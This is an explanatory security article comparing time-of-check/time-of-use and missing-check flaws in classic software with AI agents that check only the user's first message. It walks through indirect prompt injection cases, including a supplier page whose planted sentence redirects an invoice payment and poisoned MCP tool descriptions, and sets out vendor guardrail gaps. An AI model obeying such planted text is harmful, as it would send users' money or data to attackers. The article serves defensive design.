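# Check-then-act gaps in AI agents that validate input only once

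## How agents take in text, and what a single input check covers

A check-then-act gap is a weakness in a program that checks something once and later acts as if the check still covered everything the action depends on. In one form, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), something changes between the check and the use. AI agents can have a similar weakness. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action based on the results of earlier ones. It may read web pages, emails, files and notes from earlier sessions as it works. If the developer checks only the user's first message, anything the agent reads afterwards is unchecked and can change what it does.

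### The agent loop

Most agents run on the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program adds the user's request to a body of text and sends all of it to the model. The model either replies to the user or makes a tool call, which is a request for outside software to, for example, run a command or fetch a page. The model cannot run tools itself, so the agent program carries out the call, adds the output (the tool result) to the end of the text, and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without making another tool call. A turn consists of one user message and everything the agent does in response, which can include hundreds of tool calls.

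The model's context is all the text it receives when it chooses its next action. Even for the first action, the context contains much more than the user's words. Codex, for example, adds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about which files the agent may touch, and a note of the folder it is working in. Some tools may come from other companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

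Codex adds new items to the end of the context and leaves the old ones unchanged. OpenAI's engineers deliberately keep it this way so that the system can reuse computation from the previous round. A web page that the agent fetched at its second step is therefore normally still in the context at its tenth, and it can influence every choice in between. If the context grows too long for the model, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

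Software converts text into tokens before the model receives it. Each token is a number that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary, typically a word or part of a word. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's website all end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model generates more tokens to continue it.

Bolin describes a role for each item in Codex's initial prompt (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), which indicates how much weight the content should get. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that nothing inside the sequence marks the developer's orders off from material the model should summarise. Still, nothing in the model enforces the difference. Developers can train a model to rank a developer's rule above a user's request, and both above text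 from third parties, but Rijo notes that this ranking is only a preference and does not partition the text.

Databases can keep commands separate from user data. For years, attackers typed database commands into website forms, and careless sites ran them, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models can't make this separation because they only predict the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix as SQL injection does.

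### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a model to obey text that should have no authority over it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent reads while working, and needs no access to the agent itself. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

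The direct kind was reported first. According to Rijo, the company Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and the developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" that September. At that stage, people mostly expected the attacker to be the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023). They asked what happens when someone other than the user writes the prompt, and argued that once an application fetches outside text for a model, processing that text is comparable to running a stranger's code.

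To test this, they built a small chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it tools for searching, opening web addresses, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes. The tools returned prepared content, so nothing reached a real system. They also tried Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, on pages they had altered on their own computers. In both settings, text that the model retrieved could redirect it. Planted text also affected a code-completion tool in small examples, but worked much less well inside larger programs. These demonstrations established that the attack was possible and identified the channels it could come through, but the paper did not measure how often it would succeed.

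Later work has measured how often models resist injections, and the best results have improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document the company published with that model in September, reports two sets of tests. In OpenAI's own tests, which used an automated attacker to produce the injections, the model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

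Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems to measure their robustness, ran the outside test. It used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer, and the harms it looked for included unauthorised payments. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repetition explains part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap is presumably because Gray Swan used attacks selected from its competitions. For an agent on the open web, the repeated measure is probably more useful, since a planted sentence takes almost no effort to write and can stay on a page where any number of agents may read it.

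Two other web agents did far worse in StakeBench, a June 2026 benchmark that Rijo describes. It ran 3,168 adversarial trials in shopping tasks, and indirect injection succeeded in between 42% and 68% of them. The difference from OpenAI's results shows how much depends on which agent is deployed, but it doesn't measure progress, because the two sets of tests used different agents and different attacks.

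None of these sources claims that the problem is solved. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported a June talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Like David C, Fogel attributed the problem to the lack of a reliable way to enforce privileges within a single token sequence. Fogel added that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer, but can now set off a chain of real actions if the agent has tools.

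### The supplier's invoice

Suppose an office worker tells an AI assistant to read a supplier's web page and pay its invoice if the total is under $500. The page includes an instruction to the assistant to pay someone else. Anyone who can add text to the page could have written it, including someone who broke into the site. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found real websites hiding text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

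The developer of this assistant has installed one guardrail, an automatic check that can block, alter or pause what an agent reads or does. It is an input check that runs once, on the user's first message. The message is an ordinary business request, so the check correctly passes it.

The assistant then begins its loop. It fetches the page, opens the invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's address book and reads a note it stored in an earlier session. It ends the turn by asking which account to pay from, and the user answers in a second message. The table gives an illustrative size for each item as it enters the context.

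| Item | Who wrote it | Tokens | Running total | Share covered by the input check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | The user | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Supplier's page | Anyone able to edit the page | 6,000 | 6,030 | 0.5% |
| Invoice | The supplier | 2,000 | 8,030 | 0.4% |
| Address-book result | The user's company | 200 | 8,230 | 0.4% |
| Stored note | The assistant, in an earlier session | 100 | 8,330 | 0.4% |
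| Second message | The user | 20 | 8,350 | 0.4% |

When the assistant is ready to pay, the input check has covered 30 of 8,350 tokens, about 0.4%. This count excludes the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model's own output. Nearly all of the drop in coverage happens at the first tool result, and a longer task would hardly change the percentage. Checking every user message would raise coverage only to 50 tokens, or 0.6%, because about 96% of the context comes from the page and the invoice, both written outside the company.

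The 0.4% figure shows how little anyone can learn about the payment from the verdict on the first message. It doesn't measure danger, because most of the 8,000 outside tokens are harmless text such as product descriptions, delivery terms and an itemised bill. The sentence about the payee might take up 25 of them, and a check that covered everything except those 25 would cover almost all the text and still miss the attack.

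Next, the model has to fill in a payee. Its context now contains two, one from the address book and one from the sentence on the page. A well-trained model will very probably pick the one from the address book, but because of its training rather than the input check, which finished before the second payee entered the context.

### Why developers check the first message

Despite those numbers, there are decent reasons to check input once, at the start, and cost is the most obvious. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's toolkit, recommends input guardrails for fast validation before work that is expensive or has side effects. The toolkit's reference page, OpenAI's *Guardrails*, explains how this saves money. A small, cheap model reads the user's request first. If it detects misuse, it raises an error, and the large, costly model doesn't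 have to run.

In the invoice example, checking only the first message means reading 30 tokens. Checking each item once as it arrives would mean reading 8,350, or 278 times as many. A guardrail that read the entire context before each of the assistant's six choices up to the payment would read 39,000 tokens, as many as the agent's own model does. A small model can read them for less than a large one, but the cost is no longer negligible.

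To reduce the user's wait, the toolkit by default starts the input check at the same time as the main model. OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time the check fails. Developers who prefer safety and lower cost to speed can make the agent wait for the check to finish. Waiting would make no difference in the invoice example, because the first message passes the check either way.

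The running example in the documentation also shows the kind of problem an input check is meant to catch. A customer-support agent has a guardrail that detects users asking for help with their maths homework. The problem comes from the user, who wants something the service does not offer, so the user's message is the right place to check. The page describes input guardrails as intended for user input.

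Checking input once was enough, or close to it, for an early chatbot. A chatbot with no tools read only its developer's instructions and whatever the user typed, so a check on the first message covered all the outside text it had read when it wrote its first reply. Companies then connected chatbots to search engines, and outside text began to arrive in search results too, but the check still covered only the user's message.

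In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a prompt designed to get round the chatbot's rules. When Bing Chat picked up such a prompt from content it had retrieved, the session continued and the model complied. A separate output filter deleted some clearly forbidden answers while the model was still writing them, but the model kept following the planted prompt in later replies. This was one product at one time, and Microsoft has had years to change it, but the comparison is unusually clean because the service could evidently recognise prompts of this kind and stopped them only when they came in through the chat box.

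## Outdated checks and missing checks in ordinary software

Two studies of operating-system security described TOCTOU flaws in the 1970s, and programmers still introduce new ones. The page *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* in GCVE's public vulnerability database lists 1,408 cases, the newest from July 2026. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked out what causes the flaw and which repairs stop a determined attacker.

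### How a check goes out of date

A program has a TOCTOU flaw when it checks something about an object and later relies on the result, but someone can change the object in between. MITRE's *CWE-367*, the entry for this flaw in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, lists files, memory and variables in multithreaded programs as examples of objects that can change. The flaw is a race condition because the outcome depends on whether the program uses the object before or after someone else changes it.

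Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, describe two conditions that an attacker needs. The "programming condition" is a gap between a check and an action that depends on it, which a programmer can find by reading the source code. The "environmental condition" is that an untrusted person can change the checked object during the gap. Whether this is possible depends on the computer where the program runs. The same program can be safe on a machine where only the administrator can write to a certain folder, but vulnerable on a machine where everyone can.

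The change can also happen by accident. In October 2025, much of Amazon Web Services' US-EAST-1 region failed after an automated process applied an old plan of internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. The process had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then ran unusually slowly, and by the time it wrote the addresses, another process had put a newer plan in place. A clean-up process soon deleted the old plan, which removed all the service's addresses.

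### A file name is not a file

The textbook case involves Unix "setuid" programs. A Unix program normally runs with the permissions of the person who starts it, but a setuid program runs with the permissions of its owner. The owner is often root, the administrator account, which can read and change every file. *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) describes a printing program that needs root's permissions to add documents to a queue ordinary users can't touch. Those permissions also let it read everyone's private files, so it has to check that the person asking for a printout has permission to read the file.

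Since 1979, Unix has had an operation called "access" for this purpose. The program gives it a file name, and it returns whether the person running the program may read that file. If so, the program calls a separate operation, "open", with the same file name. Nothing can interrupt either operation halfway, but other programs can run between the two.

Suppose the user asks for a printout of a file called /tmp/X. The program checks the name and finds that the user may read the file. Before the program opens it, the user makes /tmp/X refer to a protected file. The program then opens /tmp/X with root's permissions, which allow it to open any file, and prints a file the user had no right to see. The check was correct when the program made it. A public security advisory in 1993 described the same flaw in several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, when they saved a record of a session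 to a file. Because xterm was writing to the file, the user could alter a protected file such as the system's list of passwords.

The underlying problem is that a file name is a set of directions. To find /projects/shared/reports/june.txt, the operating system starts at the top of the file system, looks for "projects", looks inside it for "shared", and so on until it reaches the file. It follows the directions again each time a program uses the name. Bishop and Dilger express the consequence as a formula. Let w(I, o) be true if an untrusted user can change what the name o refers to during the gap I. For a path through the folders d₁ to dₙ to a file f,

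w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One weak step anywhere in the path is enough. If anyone can replace the folder "reports", it makes no difference how well the administrator has protected june.txt.

When a program opens a file, the operating system gives it a handle (on Unix, a file descriptor), which refers directly to the file. Later operations that use the handle don't look at the name, so nobody else can redirect them. The first standard fix is therefore to open the file once and do all the checking and all the work through the handle. Bishop and Dilger reported a flaw in the mail program sendmail, which looked up a file's permissions by name and later set permissions by name. A user who changed what the name referred to could give a confidential file the looser permissions of another one. Version 8.7 fixed this by setting the permissions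 through a handle on systems that allowed it.

They had found the flaw with a simple tool that searched source code for two operations on the same file name. It reported 24 possible gaps in sendmail, and a person who examined them confirmed that 5 were real. The tool was wrong partly because it was so simple, but the researchers also proved that no tool can decide correctly for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this kind.

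A handle isn't enough for the printing program, because whether a user may read a file depends partly on the folders along the path, and the handle doesn't record those. The program can avoid the problem by dropping privileges before opening the file. It starts a small helper process, which permanently gives up root's permissions and tries to open the file as the ordinary user. The operating system checks the permissions while it opens the file, so the program no longer has to predict what the user may do. If the user isn't allowed to read the file, the attempt fails; otherwise, the helper passes the handle back to the program.

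The helper also benefits from another standard fix, which is to combine the check and the use into one operation. Dean and Hu (2004) suggested building this into Unix more directly, with a new option for "open" that would tell the operating system to apply the user's permissions instead of root's. Without a separate check beforehand, there would be no gap in which anything could change.

A handle fixes which file the program uses, but someone with permission to write to the file can still change its contents. If the program checked the contents, for example by scanning a document for viruses, the result can become outdated even while the program holds the handle.

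### The same fault in memory, networks, databases and signatures

The kernel, the core of an operating system, often has to read data from an ordinary program's memory, and the usual problem is that the data changes after the kernel checks it. In *Precise and Scalable Detection of Double-Fetch Bugs in OS Kernels*, Xu, Qian and colleagues explain why the kernel may read the same data twice. A message might be up to 4 KB long, but most are much shorter. To save memory, the kernel first reads a 4-byte field that gives the message's size, then sets aside that much space and reads the whole message. In a double-fetch bug, the program can change its memory between the two reads, so the message the kernel uses may no longer match the size it checked. The Linux kernel reads the same memory more than once in over 1,000 places, most of them harmless. Xu and colleagues' automated search found 23 new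 bugs in Linux and one in FreeBSD, another Unix-like system.

The fix is for the kernel to copy the data into memory that ordinary programs can't change, check the copy, and use only that copy. Later changes to the original then have no effect. Where copying everything at once would waste space, the kernel can keep the part it has already checked and fetch only the rest. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (2017) points out that a compiler can add a second read when it translates source code into machine instructions, so programmers sometimes cannot see it. In *SafeFetch* (2024), Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida built the copying into the Linux kernel itself. Their version stores what it first reads and returns the same data if it has to read again. This slowed the system by an average of 4.4% on one standard set of speed tests.

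The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a host name such as example.com into a numeric address, and the owner of the name controls the answer. Suppose a web service fetches pages for its users but must not reach machines inside its own company's network. It looks up the host name, checks that the address is public, and passes the name to other software, which looks it up again to fetch the page. If the owner has since changed the answer to an internal address, the service fetches a page that outsiders should never see. Security engineers call this DNS rebinding. The fix is to look up the name once and connect to the address that passed the check. As with an open file handle, changing what the name points to then no longer redirects the connection.

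In databases, the usual result is a lost update. Suppose an account holds $500 and two payments of $400 arrive together. Two processes each read the balance, check that it covers the payment, and write back a new balance of $100. The bank has paid out $800, but the recorded balance has dropped by only $400 because one update overwrote the other. A program can prevent this by making the write conditional, so that it sets the balance to $100 only if the balance is still $500. The slower write then fails, and its process has to read the new balance and decide again. Many systems compare a version number instead of the value, since a balance can change and then change back.

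The program could also lock the record, which makes the other process wait. MITRE stresses that the program must take the lock before the check, so that it uses the same object it checked. A transaction, a group of operations that the database treats as a unit, can also work if its isolation setting is strict enough. Under the default settings of many databases, two transactions can both read the old balance before either writes, so putting the check and the payment into a transaction doesn't always close the gap.

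The July 2026 case in GCVE's list is closely related. The login library Better Auth looked up a single-use authorisation code and then deleted it. Two requests that arrived together could both find the code before either deleted it, and both would succeed. A single operation that deletes the code and returns whether it was there would let only one of them through.

People make outdated checks as well. Someone reads a contract on a screen and approves it, and software then signs the file's data, which may differ from what the person read. If the file has changed since it was displayed, or contains parts that look different when someone else opens it, the signer has approved something they never saw. Attackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a similar way in February 2025, when the people approving a transfer saw a routine transaction on their screens and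 signed a different one. The remedy is again to copy first and check the copy. The software converts the document into a fixed form with no changeable parts, displays that version, and signs exactly the same data. Any later change makes the signature invalid. The signer still relies on the computer to display the document accurately, so some banks give customers a separate device that displays the payee and the amount.

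### Why a shorter gap is not enough

If closing the gap is difficult, a programmer might just make it very short. MITRE lists this as a fallback for programs that must share an object and can't check and use it in one step, but warns that it "will not fix the problem". Dean and Hu's work and the reply from Borisov and colleagues show both the appeal of this approach and its weakness.

Dean and Hu, in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, wanted a fix for the printing program's problem that would work on every kind of Unix without changes to the operating system. The helper process is relatively slow, and the rules for giving up privileges differ from one system to another. They began by proving something that many programmers already believed. No sequence of checks can be completely safe if three assumptions hold:

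- The program can check the user's permissions only through the file's name.
- No operation both checks the permissions and returns a handle.
- The attacker can win every race, which means making a change in any gap they choose.

The proof is that such an attacker can make the name refer to a permitted file during every check and to the forbidden file the rest of the time. All the checks then pass, however many there are, and every other operation finds the same forbidden file, so the program detects no inconsistency. Dean and Hu point out that the argument applies to any TOCTOU flaw in which software can't check an object and acquire it in a single step.

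To see how realistic the third assumption was, they measured how often an attacker could win one race against the ordinary check-then-open sequence. On a single-processor FreeBSD machine, 14 of a million attempts succeeded. On a similar Linux machine, 1 in 1.5 million did. The success rate was higher on Sun machines, at 1,316 in a million on an older computer and 117,573 in a million, or nearly 12%, on one with two processors.

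These figures are a reason not to rely on the gap being short. The same check and use were almost impossible to exploit on one machine and easy to exploit on another, and a programmer who tested only the Linux machine could not have known this. Even the low success rate on FreeBSD is a risk, because an attacker can automate the attempts. The million attempts took about 13 hours, so the attack succeeded roughly once an hour.

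Dean and Hu's defence was to make the attacker win many races in a row. The program checks the file and opens it, then repeats both steps k more times, each time confirming that it has opened the same file as before. That makes 2k + 2 operations, and the attacker has to change the file between each one and the next, which takes 2k + 1 successful races. If the attacker wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

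p²ᵏ⁺¹

Dean and Hu suggested k = 7, which requires the attacker to win 15 times, and estimated the chance of success at less than 1 in 10¹⁵. With their figure of nearly 12% for the two-processor machine, the formula gives about 1 in 10¹⁴, which is still negligible. They also tested repeated checks on a program they deliberately made easy to attack. On the Linux machine, 99,992 of 100,000 attacks succeeded with no repeated checks, compared with 550 with five repetitions.

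A year later, Borisov and colleagues published an attack that defeated the recommended seven repetitions in 92 of 100 trials on FreeBSD, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. With 1,000 repetitions, the attack still worked in 83 of 100 trials on Linux. They also tried to improve the defence by having the program choose at random between checking and opening at each step. With 100 rounds, their attack defeated that version in 19% to 88% of trials, depending on the system.

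The formula was sound, but Dean and Hu's estimate of p, the chance of winning a single race, was too low. They had assumed that p would be no more than about 10%, because that was roughly the best their own attacking program could do. To win 15 independent races 92% of the time, an attacker has to win each one about 99.4% of the time, and at that level requiring 15 wins hardly reduces the chance of success. Dean and Hu did recognise that an attacker who could stay exactly in step with the program would bring p close to 1, and they recommended random delays to prevent it. But p depends on the attacker's skill as well as the length of the gap, and the defender can measure it only against existing attacks.

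Borisov and colleagues also measured how long each approach takes. The table gives the average time to open one file, in microseconds, on the computers they used in 2005.

| Method | Linux | FreeBSD | Solaris | Closes the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, then open | 3 | 8 | 253 | No |
| Seven extra rounds of checking | 30 | 91 | 2,210 | No |
| 100 extra rounds of checking | 393 | 1,190 | 27,600 | No |
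| Helper with the user's permissions | 135 | 582 | 5,750 | Yes |

The helper takes about 2.5 to 6.5 times as long as seven extra rounds of checks, so Dean and Hu were right that repeated checks could be faster. At 100 rounds, the repeated checks are no longer faster. The helper's safety also doesn't depend on the attacker's speed or skill, since a successful switch gains the attacker nothing if the helper can open only what the user could already open.

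Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) broke another probabilistic defence, published in 2008. Their attack also got past a system that tried to detect races while programs were running. They advised programmers to use provably secure methods. Repeated checks may still be better than one if nothing else is available, but a new attack can show that they are weaker than estimated.

### When no check took place

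A check can also be missing altogether. Suppose an online shop's website lists only a customer's own invoices, but doesn't check who is asking when someone requests an invoice by number. A customer who types in a different number gets another person's invoice. Closing the gap between check and use would not help here, because the program never checked the request.

The rule against missing checks is called complete mediation. Saltzer and Schroeder state it in their influential 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." This includes accesses during startup, shutdown, recovery from a failure and maintenance. The rule also requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request, because a program can't check authority properly without knowing whose authority it is checking.

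Their simplest example is a computer that runs several programs at once and has to keep them out of each other's memory. The processor holds two numbers that mark out the current program's part of memory, and hardware checks the location of every read or write against them. Complete mediation is practical here because every access goes through the same hardware and the check takes very little time. Most large programs have neither advantage, and a new feature can easily add another route to the same data.

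Missing checks are also hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that mistakes that allow unwanted access don't show up in normal use, because ordinary users rarely try to do things they shouldn't. The shop could run for years without anyone reporting a problem with its invoices. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend refusing access unless a rule permits it. If a developer then forgets to write a rule, a legitimate user is refused access and soon complains.

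Complete mediation also applies to outdated checks. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, and said that the system must update any remembered result when someone's authority changes. Unix file handles don't meet this standard, because the operating system checks the user's permission when a program opens a file but not each time the program reads from it. If the owner withdraws permission after the file is opened, the program can carry on reading. A handle therefore keeps the program on the file that was checked, but doesn't ensure that the user still has permission to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that either choice has drawbacks, since cutting off access at once may badly disrupt someone's work.

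A check is outdated if the item has changed since the program checked it. The program then needs to close the gap between checking and acting, or stop the change from mattering. If nothing ever checked the item, the check is missing and the program needs a new one. If the program checked the item and nothing has changed since, but the verdict was wrong, the check itself was poor, and neither repair will improve it.

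Whether a check is outdated or missing depends on what counts as an item. Bishop and Dilger note that in the textbook case, the program checked the file that previously had the name, not the one it finally opened. If each file were a separate item, this TOCTOU flaw would be a missing check, and the distinction would disappear. It is more useful to treat an item as whatever the program reaches through a particular reference, such as a file name, a memory address, a host name or a record number. The printing program checked /tmp/X and later used /tmp/X, so its check was outdated. If a virus scanner examines every file in a folder and a file with a new name arrives an hour later, the check on that file is missing.

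The web service that fetches pages can have both an outdated check and a missing one. If it checks a host name and the name then resolves to a different address, the check is outdated. Connecting to the address that passed the check fixes this. But the page at that address may redirect the service to a second host name, and if the service follows the redirect without checking it, a check is missing. Reusing the first address doesn't fix that. The assistant paying the supplier's invoice also has a missing check. Its input check covered the user's first message, which hasn't changed, but nothing checked the supplier's page.

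## Content that enters after the input check

The missing check on the supplier's page could also count as a TOCTOU fault, because the developer checked the assistant's input before the page was added, and the assistant then acted on the input with the page included. Both descriptions fit the facts, but they suggest different repairs.

### Outdated or missing?

Let m be the user's first message, and x₁, x₂ and so on the items that enter the context later. Leaving aside the developer's instructions and the model's own output, the context after t more items is

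Cₜ = m + x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ

where + means adding an item to the end. In the invoice example, x₁ is the supplier's page, x₂ the invoice, x₃ the address-book result, x₄ the stored note and x₅ the user's second message. When the model chooses whom to pay, its context is C₅.

The input check judges C₀, which is just m. Suppose two versions of the supplier's page differ only in the planted sentence about the payee. One leads to a safe C₅ and the other to an unsafe C₅, but m is the same in both cases, so the verdict is too. A pass therefore doesn't show which context the assistant has. A better detector wouldn't help, because even one that never misjudged m would pass it in both cases.

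A fail is more informative. Let S be true of any text that contains no planted instruction. Unless someone splits an instruction between several items,

S(Cₜ) = S(m) ∧ S(x₁) ∧ … ∧ S(xₜ)

where ∧ means "and". If S(m) is false, the context is unsafe at every later step for as long as the message stays in it. If S(m) is true, the result depends entirely on the other terms. Bishop and Dilger's formula for file paths works in the same way, since one weak folder is enough to make the whole path unsafe.

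If the check covers the whole context, it is outdated because the developer checked C₀ and the assistant acted on C₅. The usual remedy is to check again just before use. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate web browsers, recommends validating as close to the time of use as possible. Here, a guardrail would check the entire context before each choice the model makes.

If each item is a separate object, the result of checking the user's message is still valid, but the page has not been checked. Complete mediation then requires checking every item as it arrives.

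This failure is usually better treated as a missing check than as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, because several standard TOCTOU repairs wouldn't help. Even if the assistant started the instant the input check finished, it would still fetch the page afterwards. Freezing a copy of the checked input would keep out the planted sentence, but also the invoice that the assistant has to read. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) also describes TOCTOU in agents differently, as a case where an agent validates something external, such as a file or a response from another service, which then changes before the agent uses it, whereas here the assistant never validated the supplier's page.

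Rechecking the whole context fixes the problem, and it can catch an instruction that an attacker has split across two items. But in the invoice example, it requires nearly five times as much reading as checking each item once. Checking items separately also makes it easier to be stricter with a stranger's website than with the company's address book.

One objection to both readings is that, as with SQL injection, the fault may lie in mixing commands with data rather than in checking too little. If the model couldn't take a sentence on a web page as an instruction, a planted sentence would be harmless even if nobody had checked it. For the same reason, Microsoft describes system prompts, the standing instructions developers write for an agent, as useful but not enforceable.

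The objection is right about the cause, but nobody has found a way to remove that cause, and developers still have to decide where to put their checks. The same cause limits what they can expect from a detector for planted instructions, especially one that is itself a language model reading the same text. Other checks don't have this weakness. For example, a rule that the assistant may only pay accounts in the company's address book works even if no detector notices the sentence on the page.

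### How unchecked text gets in

The term "input guardrail" can be misleading. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) uses it for checks on user messages, tool results and stored memory, whereas OpenAI's input guardrails run only on the user's message. A product with "input guardrails" may therefore check content from only one of these sources or from several.

Tool results are the most obvious way for content to enter after the input check. Many contain text from outsiders, even when the tool itself is trustworthy. For example, an email tool built by the user's own company returns whatever strangers have written to the user. AWS's guide *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* warns that such text can influence an agent before a guardrail on the model evaluates it.

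Each new tool adds a route that existing checks don't automatically cover. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration banking agent that was supposed to verify authorisation before reading or changing any sensitive customer's data. The agent had a well-tested rule for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage accounts and client records never used it.

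In a benchmark of 72 test prompts, the agent violated the requirement 8% of the time. Adding a warning to its instructions reduced this to 6%. A single rule based on how sensitive the record was, regardless of which service it came from, eliminated the violations without blocking legitimate requests. The test cases were synthetic and the rule was unrelated to injection, but the supplier's page also went unchecked because a check that was correct where it ran did not run everywhere it should have.

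Web pages and documents can arrive in two ways. The agent may fetch them with a tool, as the assistant did with the supplier's page. Or the application may use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model runs. These passages arrive with the user's message, but a check that reads only the user's words will skip them. Microsoft lets developers run its detector for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages on both user input and tool results.

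A retrieved page can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. AWS gives the example of an agent that treats inaccurate content as authoritative and makes skewed recommendations about lending, healthcare or the law. If someone broke into the supplier's website and replaced the account number, a detector for planted instructions would miss the change because the page would contain no instructions.

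A model learns what each tool does and how to use it from the tool's description. These descriptions are normally in the context before the user's first message, so a check on that message doesn't cover them. With MCP, another company may write the descriptions and later change them. Microsoft (2026) warns that such a change can redirect an agent as effectively as a change to its system prompt. In Microsoft's example, the agent uses an approved tool, queries a database with an analyst's own permissions, and sends data to a server on the allowlist. Each step is legitimate, so checking them one at a time may reveal nothing wrong.

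The check on a planted tool description may be outdated, because the supplier changed the description after someone reviewed it, or missing, because nobody reviewed it. Missing checks seem to be common. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, describes a test of seven prominent MCP clients, the programs that connect agents to MCP servers. Most of the clients did no static validation against planted instructions in tool descriptions. The review also describes a study of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found such instructions, known as tool poisoning, or similar MCP-specific problems in 5.5% of them.

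MCP servers can also exchange text with an agent outside ordinary tool calls. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope* that an agent can read stored documents and prompts from a server, and that a server can send requests to the agent program. A guardrail that runs only on tool calls and tool results may cover neither.

The last route is messages from other agents. Suppose one agent reads the supplier's page and sends a summary to a second agent, which makes the payment. The summary can include the false payee without showing that it came from a web page. AWS warns that guardrails on each agent's model don't inspect the data that agents pass to each other through their tools.

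*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a single system meant to cover most of these routes. The system intercepts user messages, new tools and their descriptions, tool calls, tool results and agents' replies before they take effect. It uses separate detectors for direct injection in user messages, indirect injection in tool results, and tool calls that would change something the user didn't ask to change.

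### Where vendors put their checks

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, calls its checks guardrails. According to OpenAI's guide as of late November 2026, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, and tool guardrails run only on the function tools (tools the developer defines in code) that the developer attaches them to. A tool guardrail can examine a call before it runs and the result afterwards. It can let the agent continue, replace the call or result with a message, or stop the run.

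The risk from the supplier's page therefore depends on how the assistant fetches it. If the assistant uses a tool the developer wrote, a tool guardrail can check the page before the model reads it. If the assistant uses OpenAI's hosted web search, a tool guardrail can't check the page, because OpenAI excludes hosted tools from tool guardrails. Tool guardrails also don't apply to built-in tools that operate a computer or run commands, or to handoffs, in which one agent passes the conversation to another.

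Arcjet, which sells its own agent security product, reviewed OpenAI's documentation on 25 September 2026. It found that tool guardrails could by then also cover tools from local MCP servers, and that a separate hook let developers filter the text going to the model. For developers who need to check every custom tool call, OpenAI recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect.

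Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails work at the boundary of the model. They check the prompt before every model call and the response after it. AWS lists four exposures that remain if developers rely on these checks alone:

- The agent may pass unchecked content from the model to a tool.
- Outside data may enter the agent without a check.
- Inaccurate or misleading content may affect the model's reasoning.
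- One agent may pass bad data to others.

An agent adds each tool result to the next prompt, so a guardrail that checks the whole prompt before every model call also checks those results. If developers mark only parts of the prompt for evaluation, the guardrail can miss them. Even a complete check of the prompt doesn't cover the call that the model then makes to a tool.

AWS adds three checkpoints: before a request reaches the model, before a tool call runs, and after the tool returns a result. It calls the last one "outbound", although this checkpoint checks incoming text when an agent fetches web pages. The guide describes the first checkpoint as covering user input, data from other agents, MCP servers and retrieved documents, but the sample code checks only the newest user message at that point. Other sources therefore need either the tool-result checkpoint or more code.

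Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, has four checkpoints: user input, tool calls, tool results and final output. As of June 2026, the two tool checkpoints were in preview. Microsoft says that an agent's guardrail fully overrides the guardrail on its model. In Microsoft's example, both guardrails check user input and final output for violent content, but the agent's guardrail has no such setting for tool calls or results, so Foundry doesn't scan them for violence.

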